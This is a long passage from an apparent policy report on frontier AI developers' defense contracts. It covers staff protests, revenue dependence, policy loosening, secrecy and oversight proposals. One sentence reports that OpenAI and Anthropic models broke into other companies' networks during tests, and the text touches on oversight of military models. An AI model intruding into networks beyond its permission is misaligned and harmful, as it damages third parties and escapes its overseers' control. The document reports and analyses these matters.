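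Turner left on 9 June without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director for Android security, also resigned that month. Collins (2026) reported his reasons in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, a headline taken from his statement. Dean left later in the summer. Turner praised him for honoring the pledge but acknowledged that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon deal.

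Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, had worked on using AI to save energy in the electricity grid. She objected to the Pentagon deal and to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), a senior manager refused her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and her posts linking to articles containing the word "genocide" disappeared from internal channels. Google says Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work. Liguori stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned on 20 October. In her resignation letter, quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she urged her colleagues to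 "stay human".

She also revealed that DeepMind's contracts barred staff for life from disparaging the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that Google would ease the terms for new hires, and an executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former staff who criticize it. This is the clearest concession anyone has won from Google since the deal. It makes future protest safer but doesn't restrict what the Pentagon may do with Gemini.

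### Technical and moral grounds

Scientists and engineers may refuse work on technical grounds, arguing that the system will not work safely, or on moral grounds, arguing that the work would be wrong even if it did.

| Refusal | Main ground | Number of people | Cost to them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parnas, 1985 | Technical | 1 | $1,000 a day in fees | Software reliability became a central dispute, but SDI continued |
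| Physicists' pledge, 1985–86 | Both | About 6,500 | Research money that most had not sought | Congress gave SDI less than requested, partly for other reasons |
| KAIST boycott, 2018 | Moral | More than 50 | Joint work for five days | A promise on autonomous weapons, but the center stayed open |
| Letter to Pichai, 2026 | Moral | More than 600 | Risk to their careers | Google signed the deal |
| Turner, Mayrhofer and Liguori, 2026 | Mostly moral | 3 | Their jobs | The deal stands, but Google relaxed its gag clause |

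The technical objection to SDI had the advantage that even people who wanted a missile shield could accept it. Congress could also ask its own experts to check Parnas's reasoning, and the panel he left agreed with part of his criticism when it rejected central control. But a technical objection can stop applying once the technology improves. Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons, for example, will weaken as models become more reliable. An engineer who would refuse to build even a perfectly reliable weapon should say so from the start.

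Moral objections don't expire in this way, but managers can reject them without having to answer a factual claim. Moral objections have sometimes worked faster than technical ones. KAIST gave its assurance within days, and Google let its Maven contract lapse. But Google dropped its ban on weapons work seven years later, when few employees could have forced it to keep the ban.

The success of a refusal seems to depend less on the reasons for it than on what the refusers can withhold. A university needs foreign colleagues, and the researchers boycotting KAIST asked only for a promise that its president could easily make. The physicists withheld their labor from a program that had plenty of other applicants. Google needs its AI researchers, but most of the people who signed the letter to Pichai did not threaten to leave. By July, Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal.

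Workers can be fired for protesting. Hossam Nasr helped organize a vigil for Palestinians at Microsoft's campus in October 2024 and says the company fired him by phone the next day, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. Workers with families or employer-sponsored visas may reasonably decide that adding their names isn't worth that risk, so the number of signatures may understate how many people object.

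### Should objectors stay?

Critics of resignation argue that it removes the people most likely to object the next time. The economist Hirschman similarly observed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Suppose that 200 people in a laboratory of 4,000 oppose military work. If 50 of them resign and are replaced by people who don't mind the work, the share of objectors falls only from 5% to 3.75%. But opposition weakens much more if those 50 wrote the petitions. Before Turner left DeepMind, he had helped to gather 250 signatures in a day or two.

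In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner disputes Hassabis's argument for staying involved to keep influence. He thinks that if this influence could not produce one binding term in the Pentagon deal, it is unlikely to produce one later. He admits that Hassabis may have averted something worse, and that the Pentagon would probably have rejected Turner's own counteroffer, though Google could then have walked away.

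The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is weak evidence for either side. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany was not close to having a bomb, and the work continued. In July 1945 about 70 scientists who had stayed petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a public chance to surrender. The petition did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

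Resignation is more useful when it gives people outside the organisation something new to act on. Liguori had argued with her colleagues for about eight months before she stopped working, and Google's contracts had not changed. Within weeks of her going public, the company retreated on the gag clause. The union she had helped organise continued without her. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), current employees say the bad publicity may have made management more cautious in dealing with the union.

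The union is trying to turn individual objections into a lasting power to refuse. In May its members at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, according to Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). That figure covers only union members. According to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*, their demands included an end to military use of DeepMind's AI and an independent ethics body. The company declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks, according to The Manila Times' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionize, offers talks* (2026). About 1,200 London employees will soon vote on whether the union should represent them.

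The organizers want a right to decline projects on ethical grounds, while DeepMind's lawyers argue that the union may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. The organizers feel some urgency because they expect companies to claim soon that AI can replace researchers too.

A right to decline work would partly address the criticism of resignation, since objectors could keep their jobs and continue to argue. A developer that accepted the sample offer could grant this right without waiting for a union. It could let engineers decline to work on target ranking with no harm to their careers, and tell the board how many declined and why. If several of the engineers who know the model best declined because they thought it would misidentify buildings, the board should have someone independent test that claim before the Pentagon uses the model.

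## Whether defense work changes a developer's mission

Defense work can change a developer's mission without anyone planning it. A developer that set out to build AI that benefits everyone might sign one contract for maintenance paperwork and, ten years later, choose its research projects based on what the Pentagon will buy. An engineer who stays at the company to argue against military work may still see it change in this way.

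A developer can change its policy on military work without drifting from its mission. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", which doesn't commit the company to pacifism. Its leaders could drop a ban on military work because they thought it served the mission badly, or because a customer wanted it gone. Outsiders couldn't tell which from the policy change alone.

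### How a customer changes its supplier

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik gave the classic account of money's influence in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). According to their resource dependence theory, organizations tend to give way to whoever controls the outside resources they need to survive. A company depends heavily on a customer if the customer's money is important, the customer can freely withhold it, and the company can't easily replace it. Importance depends only partly on size, since few offices could work without electricity even though it is a small part of their costs.

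The theory predicts that a developer will move toward the wishes of a dominant customer but can turn down one customer among thousands. It also predicts that a customer has less power over a supplier it can't do without. Salancik found some support for the theory in a 1979 study of large American defense contractors. Firms that relied more on government sales were generally more responsive to an inquiry about their affirmative action for women.

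**Hiring** can change a company even if the money doesn't. Suppose that 300 of a laboratory's 1,000 staff object to ranking targets. The laboratory then doubles in size, but objectors now prefer to apply elsewhere, so only 10% of the new staff object. The share of objectors falls from 30% to 20%, though nobody has changed their mind. If 100 of the original objectors also resign and the laboratory replaces them from the same pool, the share falls to 15.5%. New directors can have a similar effect. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board in June 2024. He knows better than most directors how an agency might misuse a model, but he is also likely to find intelligence work more natural than they do.

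Classified work also has sunk costs. A developer has to build secure offices and wait for the government to clear its staff. Suppose this costs $30 million. A later contract that pays $20 million and costs $10 million to carry out would not have justified the expense, but once the offices exist it earns a $10 million profit. Accepting it makes financial sense, but the danger is that the company considers each new use on its own, finds it cheap, and ends up doing work it would never have built the offices for. The cleared staff will also want work. Drawing on organizational theory, Blanchard makes the related point in *From Infinite Scroll to Command and Control* that practices that bring a business success become highly entrenched.

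The customer may also be a government that can punish the company. That matters most if the money turns out to be small.

### How much money is at stake

The sample offer would bring in $100 million a year, or 1% of the developer's revenue. The real contracts are even smaller relative to revenue. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) compared Anthropic's contract of up to $200 million with its annual revenue of $14 billion. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* concluded that the contract would not meaningfully change OpenAI's revenue. That revenue was $13 billion for 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

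The table assumes that the Pentagon pays each developer the full $200 million, evenly over two years.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | $100 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample offer | $10 billion | 1% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $14 billion | 0.7% |
| Anthropic, at the rate of July to September 2026 | $67 billion | 0.15% |
| Google's parent company, Alphabet, 2024 | $350 billion | 0.03% |

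These shares are probably too high, because $200 million is a ceiling. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's contract in June 2025, it committed only about $2 million at the start.

None of the three companies publishes a separate figure for defense revenue, though Anthropic comes closest. Its prospectus put government agency contracts at less than 1% of annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). If the same limit applied to the first half of 2026, when the company took in $16.3 billion, its government contracts brought in less than $163 million. That figure would include civilian agencies, but it may leave out what contractors such as Palantir pay to use Claude in their own military work.

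Other parties have far more financial power over Anthropic than the Pentagon ever had. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that a single equipment lease commits the company to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. That is about $25 billion a year, or 250 times what the Pentagon would have paid. Investors have provided $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound more like a normal company. If he is right, investors may already be changing how Anthropic describes its mission, as resource dependence theory would predict. For an employee worried about mission drift, the stock market is probably a bigger concern than the Pentagon.

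xAI may be an exception. It belongs to SpaceX, which launches satellites for the US government. SpaceX told investors that good relations with government agencies are critical to its business. xAI was also the first of the four developers to accept the Pentagon's terms for classified work, reportedly without restrictions. The theory would predict that, though its owner, Elon Musk, might have agreed to the terms anyway.

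### A customer that is also a regulator

A developer can't do business without the right to sell its models, which the American government can withhold and no one else can grant. By Pfeffer and Salancik's reasoning, the government would therefore have great influence even over a developer that earned no money from government work.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to ensure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic warned investors that something similar could happen again. Lawfare dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

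Anthropic has not said how much revenue it lost, but a rough calculation suggests the loss could have been large. The company earned about $90 million a day on average in the first half of the year. If losing the two models cost it only 10% of that, it would have lost about $171 million over 19 days, well over the most its Pentagon contract could pay in a year. Anthropic would also struggle to survive a long interruption. Franzen notes that many of its customers have made no long-term commitment, while it must pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses it.

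The order shows that the government can stop a developer's sales within days, but not that it was punishing Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Fortune (2026) reported that while Anthropic's engineers were in Washington arguing against the order, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The timing is suspicious, but the Pentagon had been planning the move for months. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request although it was already supplying the Pentagon, so a military contract evidently doesn't exempt a developer from regulation.

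Fear can still influence a board that has no proof of a connection. Anthropic's filing discusses its dispute with the Pentagon at length, including the supply-chain risk designation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) groups that dispute with possible nationalization as political risks to the company. Directors who read such a list may avoid a confrontation with the Pentagon, even though losing an ordinary customer of the same size would cost only 1% of revenue.

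This weakens one common argument for refusing defense work. Turning down the sample offer would keep the developer from relying on Pentagon money and hiring staff for Pentagon work, but it would not free the developer from government pressure, and it might make the government less friendly. The best protection against this pressure is enough money to withstand it. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, and the company has not publicly given up its two exclusions since the June order. A smaller developer with three months of cash might have given them up within a week.

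### What the policies said

All three companies have loosened their written limits on military work since 2018.

| Date | Developer | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Until 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | Bars "weapons development" and "military and warfare" |
| From 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | Bars using its services to "develop or use weapons", with no mention of the military |
| 29 October 2025 | OpenAI | Bars "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval" |
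| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI | Pentagon contract for "all lawful purposes", with exclusions |
| 7 June 2018 | Google | Rules out weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" |
| 4 February 2025 | Google | Removes the list of ruled-out uses and promises "appropriate human oversight" |
| April 2026 | Google | Pentagon agreement, reportedly for "any lawful government purpose" |
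| June 2024 | Anthropic | Lets selected agencies do "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Insists on only two exclusions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons |

OpenAI's old ban on military use was broad enough to cover an army hospital's appointment letters. The company presented its January 2024 usage policy, which dropped the ban, as clearer and easier to read. After Biddle reported the change in The Intercept, OpenAI said some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency to secure open-source software. By December it had agreed to work with the weapons company Anduril on defenses against drones. Shoker, who was often asked for feedback on these policies at OpenAI, calls the 2024 wording light on specifics. She thinks AI companies keep their usage policies vague and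 change them often to preserve their leaders' "optionality".

Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons, along with anything else whose main purpose or use was to injure people or directly help someone injure them. But Google said in the same announcement that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. When it removed its list of excluded uses in 2025, it described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

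Anthropic's 2024 exception was narrow. Even for the agencies it had selected, the company kept its bans on "the design or use of weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance, and malicious cyber operations". In February 2026, it listed operational planning and cyber operations among its military customers' uses of Claude, and objected only to fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had therefore already moved a long way toward the Pentagon's position before it refused the Pentagon. In the talks about GenAI.mil, it had agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions at the Pentagon's request.

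### The case for honest revision

People who defend these changes point out how much the world has changed since Google wrote its principles in 2018. At the time, no company sold a chatbot that could summarize a thousand intelligence reports, Russia had not launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and there was much less evidence that the Chinese military was buying AI. They argue that a company that kept its 2018 policy out of loyalty to its past views would be acting out of stubbornness rather than principle.

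The old ban on "military and warfare" was also hard to apply to general-purpose models. Such a ban makes sense for a product with a few known uses, but for a model that can write almost any document, it forbids much harmless work along with the dangerous kind. Replacing it with a ban on particular harms was a reasonable improvement, provided the new wording still prevented those harms.

This defense is persuasive for OpenAI's decision to permit cybersecurity projects and for Anthropic's first exception, but less so for the 2026 agreements. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" seven weeks after Hegseth's January order to put such wording into every AI contract, and Google reportedly accepted similar terms in April. The Pentagon had changed its terms in those weeks, while little had changed in Russia or China. OpenAI can fairly reply that it believes elected governments should decide how to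 use the technology, and that it obtained exclusions. But the timing still suggests that the Pentagon's demand determined when the wording changed and what it became.

### Telling revision from drift

One useful test is whether the company stated its reason beforehand. If a developer says in advance what would make it reconsider a ban, outsiders can check whether that condition was met. Google said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned, but it didn't specify what would make it permit weapons work. OpenAI gave its reasons only after a reporter noticed the change. Amodei has done better on fully autonomous weapons. He objects that today's models are too unreliable and that proper oversight is missing, so if Anthropic one day accepts such weapons, critics can ask for evidence on both points. Shoker objects that criteria like these are not self-evident, and she is right that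 "reliable" could mean many things. A developer could fix this by naming an acceptable error rate and an outside tester in advance.

It also helps to ask whether the company **lost anything by the change**. In October 2018, Google withdrew from bidding on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its original principles. It also lacked some of the necessary certifications. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business and much else through its refusal in February 2026. By contrast, each time a company in the table loosened its policy, a market opened to it.

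A profitable change can still be honest, so it is weaker evidence of mission drift than a costly change is of honesty. Suppose honest revisions make money half the time and drift makes money 95% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should raise the chance of drift to about 66% after a profitable change, but lower it to about 9% after a costly one. A company can therefore improve its reputation more by giving up money once than by explaining several lucrative decisions well.

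The last test is who could have said no. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so ordinary shareholders could not have stopped the change in 2025. OpenAI's nonprofit board could have objected in January 2024, but there is no public record that it voted. By then, most of the directors who had tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, two months earlier had left.

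People without a formal vote can sometimes say no as well. Backlash led OpenAI to amend its Pentagon contract. Fortune (2026) reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new wording on surveillance a significant improvement but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. Some employees and analysts asked for independent lawyers to read the whole contract and share their analysis with concerned staff. That would be a better check than a petition, because people who sign a petition can object only to what they have been allowed to see.

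By these tests, OpenAI's and Google's changes look more like drift than their defenders admit, though the evidence is far from conclusive. Anthropic's record is mixed, because it conceded most of its restrictions to its customer but then accepted a large loss to keep the last two.

### Which safeguards would work?

A developer could **cap its defense revenue** at, say, 5% of the total. This would be easy to check and would prevent the kind of reliance that resource dependence theory describes. But the sample offer would use only a fifth of that allowance, and no frontier developer appears to be near the limit. A percentage cap also grows with the company. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so a 1% cap would have risen from under $12 million for the first half of 2025 to $163 million for the first half of 2026. A revenue cap also wouldn't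 restrict work done for almost no money, such as Anthropic's offer to supply Claude at nominal cost during the handover.

A board veto is more useful because it can apply to uses instead of money. A developer could require a two-thirds board vote, with written reasons, to approve each new kind of military work. OpenAI could hold such a vote before working for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, since its contract requires a new agreement for that work.

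How independent a veto is depends on who holds it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company controlled by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to stockholders. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

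The independence of Anthropic's trustees protects the company from the temptation of money better than from government threats. A trustee with no shares has no financial reason to want the Pentagon's $100 million, but may still vote to give way if the government threatens to halt all the company's sales. The trust's power to choose directors also doesn't let it approve contracts. If Anthropic wanted the trustees to guard its limits on military use, it could require their consent to loosen those limits.

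Anthropic is also a **public benefit corporation**, a company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This structure legally protects directors who turn down profitable work, but doesn't require them to turn any down. The protection matters more once a company has public stockholders. A director could sincerely argue that ranking targets benefits humanity by deterring war, and another could argue the opposite. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue over how directors balance these interests, so the family of someone killed in a mistaken strike can't.

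Some developers put government work in a separate unit. OpenAI's 2025 contract, for instance, went to a subsidiary called OpenAI Public Sector. Separation makes it easier for other engineers to avoid the work and keeps the cost of secure offices visible in one set of accounts. But the jobs of everyone in the unit depend on government work, so they will nearly always favor the next contract. The unit should be able to carry out approved work but not to approve new uses.

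A developer that accepted the sample offer could combine the more promising of these safeguards without much difficulty. Before signing, the board would publish its limits and the evidence that would persuade it to change them. It would announce any loosening of those limits 60 days before it took effect, and let lawyers the staff had chosen read the contract. If the Pentagon wanted a new use sooner than that, the board could approve it, but would have to explain publicly why it had broken its own rule.

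## What classified work does to promises of openness

A board that publishes its limits on military work may be unable to publish evidence that the customer respects them. When the government classifies a fact, a developer may share it only with people who hold a security clearance and need it for their work. Telling anyone else can be a crime. Frontier developers have promised to report how they test each model, let outsiders test it, disclose serious incidents, publish their rules on use and protect staff who raise concerns. All of these promises are harder to keep when the customer is on a classified network.

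### What the law now requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) made much of this compulsory for large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and, whenever they release a new or substantially modified model, its intended uses and a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk. They must also disclose how far they involved outside testers, though they don't have to hire any. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

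The California law makes several exceptions for national security. Developers may redact what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy permits and keep the full text for five years. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. This is the widest exception, because the developer and the Pentagon write the contract. If they agree that the company may not report incidents on a classified network, the law no longer requires it to report them. A developer that wants to keep the duty to report can refuse such a clause.

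Even without these allowances, the law would not cover most mistakes in target ranking. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed something like murder or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Putting a school on a target list for a commander to approve meets none of these additional conditions, so the law would not cover that mistake regardless of the number of deaths.

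The EU's AI Act exempts purely military AI but not a model's public version. INNOQ's *Article 2* reproduces the rule that the Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so it applies to American developers too. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* officially justifies the exemption by citing the EU treaties and the role of international law in military matters. The exemption's boundary is unclear in practice because national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out. A border agency that uses one system against both smugglers and terrorists could argue that its work falls under either category.

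### What happens to each promise

**Model reports** lose most of their content. A custom model that refuses less may well count as "substantially modified", in which case the developer must publish a report on it but can redact the interesting parts. OpenAI's classified contract has a section on testing and refining its "Mission Models", which is what the disputed document about "minimal refusal rates" called such models. Biddle found that the government had blacked out everything in that section. A Pentagon official offered to look into sharing the correct version of the disputed document, then stopped replying. A safety researcher without clearance can therefore learn that a custom model exists and that somebody tests it, but not whether it passed.

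Outside evaluators can still test the public version, which would reveal weaknesses it shares with the military version, but not how the military version behaves with the army's data and tools. The Pentagon learns more than the public does, because all four contracts from July 2025 require the companies to give it forecasts of the dangers of their next models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products' risks. Her objection is stronger for a classified briefing, which no independent expert can dispute.

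**Incident disclosure** depends on the developer knowing about the incident. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab, he said he did not know. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. If a model did the same from a classified network, the public might never hear of it. California requires a report within 15 days if a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt, but the report goes to a state office and is exempt from public records requests.

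Classified work should interfere least with promises to publish rules on use, since a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, for example, reveals nothing about any operation. But California requires a developer to publish only its "generally applicable" restrictions, so it can leave an exception for one customer undisclosed.

**Staff who raise concerns** have only narrow protection. The strongest part of the California law covers only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had reduced the number of people who qualify. The law protects those people if they go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not if they go to a newspaper. It also doesn't authorize anyone to give military secrets to a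 state official, so the realistic choices for a classified concern are an inspector general or a congressional committee.

Secrecy can also make the model less safe. An engineer with a security clearance might see it confuse schools with barracks and be unable to tell the colleague training the next version about the error.

### Who can look instead

Several groups of people with clearances could check what the public can't.

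| Overseer | What it can see | Whom it reports to | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cleared staff and classifiers | Use of the model on OpenAI's cloud | OpenAI's management | OpenAI can change its safeguards, or end the contract over a breach |
| The Pentagon's weapons testers | Test data on the programs they oversee, including secret ones | The defense secretary and Congress | Little directly, though a bad report can delay a program |
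| The Pentagon's inspector general | Most of the department's records | The defense secretary and Congress | Nothing directly, but it can recommend changes |
| Congressional committees | What the Pentagon tells them, or what they can force it to hand over | The full Congress and voters | Any program, by cutting its money or changing the law |

OpenAI's staff are closest to the model, and the company says they include safety and alignment researchers. But they work for the company that profits from the contract, and a classifier has only part of the relevant information. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* quotes Amodei arguing that a model lacks information about whether a human will approve a strike, or whether the data it is analyzing came from Americans. A cleared researcher could ask the officers, but it is unknown whether the contract entitles the researcher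 to an answer, because the government redacted the contract's whole section on "System Oversight". The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but they leave out those companies' contracts for classified networks, which could have one.

Overseers inside the government are more independent of the developer but less independent of the customer. A president can dismiss an inspector general, as President Trump did to the Pentagon's in January 2025. Congress has the most power but may lack the facts. Senator Warren sits on the Senate committee that oversees the Pentagon, but she had to ask for the text of the May agreements by letter.

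### Does secrecy defeat oversight?

Shoker argues that several kinds of opacity compound one another in military AI. Nobody can fully explain why a language model gives a particular answer. Defense and intelligence agencies keep secrets as a matter of policy, and war zones are full of confusion and disinformation.

Her argument is strongest after something goes wrong. To find out why a missile hit a school, an investigator needs to know what the model recommended, what the officers did with it and who was in the building. If there is an independent 50% chance of establishing each of these, the chance of establishing all three is 12.5%. Each gap also gives somebody an excuse. The developer can blame the officers, the officers can blame old data, and the government can dispute the number of dead.

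Defenders of secrecy reply that an enemy who knew which buildings the software flags, or which errors it makes, could use that knowledge to kill people. They add that the United States has overseen secret weapons for decades without showing them to the public. In 1990, three physicists with clearances reviewed the safety of American nuclear warheads for a House committee and published an unclassified report that recommended changes. A separate Pentagon office has overseen weapons testing for more than four decades, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) from GAO, Congress's audit agency.

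This reply shows that cleared oversight can work, but only with enough staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the testing office cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office oversaw 173 weapon programs that year, so the cut would raise the load from about 1.4 programs per post to nearly six. Staffing has since partly recovered, but GAO found that the remaining officers had to cover programs outside their expertise and that losing secure rooms had made classified work harder to oversee.

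Oversight of AI looks no better. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The Pentagon's January AI strategy also treats testing as a "blocker" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive, according to *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the strategy. A warhead may stay the same for years, whereas Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of release, so AI testers need to work faster than their predecessors did, with fewer people. Until that changes, developers shouldn't tell the public that government testing makes up for what they can't disclose.

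Even so, GAO publicly described the weaknesses of partly secret oversight without exposing any weapon. Developers could do something similar.

### What a developer could disclose

**Contract terms** are the easiest place to start with disclosure. San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* had to rely on a person not authorized to speak publicly to report that the tools must be used in ways consistent with civil liberties. Disclosing that requirement seems unlikely to help an enemy. Lawfare explains that if these deals are "Other Transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules, nobody can judge whether a red line is enforceable without seeing the negotiated terms. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* suggests that developers report which safeguards each contract includes and which they waived. However,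 published terms show only what the Pentagon promised.

**Counts of uses by category** would show more about practice. A developer could publish how many requests in a year concerned maintenance, message summaries and target ranking, and how many its classifiers stopped. Monthly counts could warn an enemy of an attack if target-ranking requests jumped from 1,000 to 30,000. A yearly total of 41,000, published six months late, would be much less useful to the enemy. American rules already let technology companies publish the number of national security orders they receive, but only in broad ranges.

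Counts are a poor measure of harm, since one request could produce a list of 500 targets. The government may also claim to own the figures. According to Lawfare, a draft clause for civilian AI purchases, published in March 2026, treated logs and other usage-linked information as government data. The June revision is narrower but leaves important terms undefined. A developer that wants to publish counts should get permission written into the contract.

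Outside auditors with security clearances could check whether the safeguards work. Toda wants lawmakers to create independent technical review bodies with the authority to do this on classified networks. Auditors with legal authority would be better than ones the company hires, because the Pentagon could not simply turn them away. But the government grants the clearances and could withhold them from people it considers hostile. The public would still have to trust the auditors' one-line verdict.

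Delayed disclosure works badly if it means waiting for ordinary declassification, which can take 25 years. A developer would do better to disclose the model's fault without disclosing the operation that revealed it. If officers find that the model relies too heavily on old addresses, its engineers could try to reproduce the mistake with invented addresses on an unclassified computer, fix it and publish the result 90 days later. The Pentagon might object that the fault is a secret while other units still use the old version, and it would sometimes be right. The two sides should therefore agree on a deadline and on who can extend it.

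### Turner's framework

The most detailed proposal is Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which he drafted while trying to change Google's Pentagon deal. It sets two red lines. The first requires a person to exercise real judgment over each attack, which rules out systems that recommend targets too fast for anyone to evaluate. The second bars the company's AI from turning bulk data into profiles of people whom nobody has individually identified as subjects of investigation. The framework still allows missile defense and logistics.

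A seven-member review body would check contracts against these limits. Two or three members with top-secret clearances would read the classified details and write unclassified summaries for the others. If a majority distrusted a summary, it could send in another cleared reviewer, possibly from outside the company. The government could not use classification to hide a contract's existence, agency or general purpose from the body.

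The framework also gives uncleared staff a way to learn of a failure. Anyone assigned to a deployment could ask for its status and would get an answer within ten business days. If they learned that the deployment had broken a limit and that leadership had overridden the finding, the company could not make them keep working on it. Nobody could remove the monitoring systems without the review body's approval.

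The framework's biggest legal weakness concerns the summaries. Turner treats the reviewers' conclusions as the company's own work, which the government has no authority to classify. But classified information remains classified when paraphrased, so a reviewer could probably write "does not meet the standard" but might not be able to explain why. The framework offers reviewers outside lawyers and excuses them from reporting if those lawyers confirm a real legal risk.

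The proposal is less open than it first appears. The yearly count of overrides would go to AI employees, not the public. The body's findings would be privileged legal documents, which the company could withhold from someone suing over a death but show to a court when they helped its defense. The privilege may have been meant to interest Google's lawyers, but a court might not accept it, since a lawyer's presence doesn't make every discussion legal advice. A developer that cares about openness should publish the yearly counts and let an independent investigator read the findings.

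Under Turner's framework, the maintenance work in the sample offer could begin at once, with a review within 15 business days. Message summaries and target ranking would need a review before the company signed. The company would also refuse the words "all lawful purposes" unless its cleared reviewers could read the government's legal memos on the intended uses. The Pentagon would probably resist that condition most, but the company would learn from the memos what the government thinks the law allows.

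## What defense work costs in trust at home and abroad

People who can't see how the Pentagon uses a model have to decide how far to trust the company that made it. Users tell the company's chatbot private things, and foreign governments and firms let it handle their files. Universities share data with the company, and recruits commit their careers to it. The developer's own government needs to know that the model will keep working during a war. A contract that reassures the Pentagon can alarm the other groups, so a board should estimate how much trust the company would lose with each one.

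Opinion polls are poor evidence of how much trust a developer loses over a defense contract, because people who disapprove of the contract may keep using the product. People's behavior after the announcement is better evidence.

### The "Cancel ChatGPT" weekend

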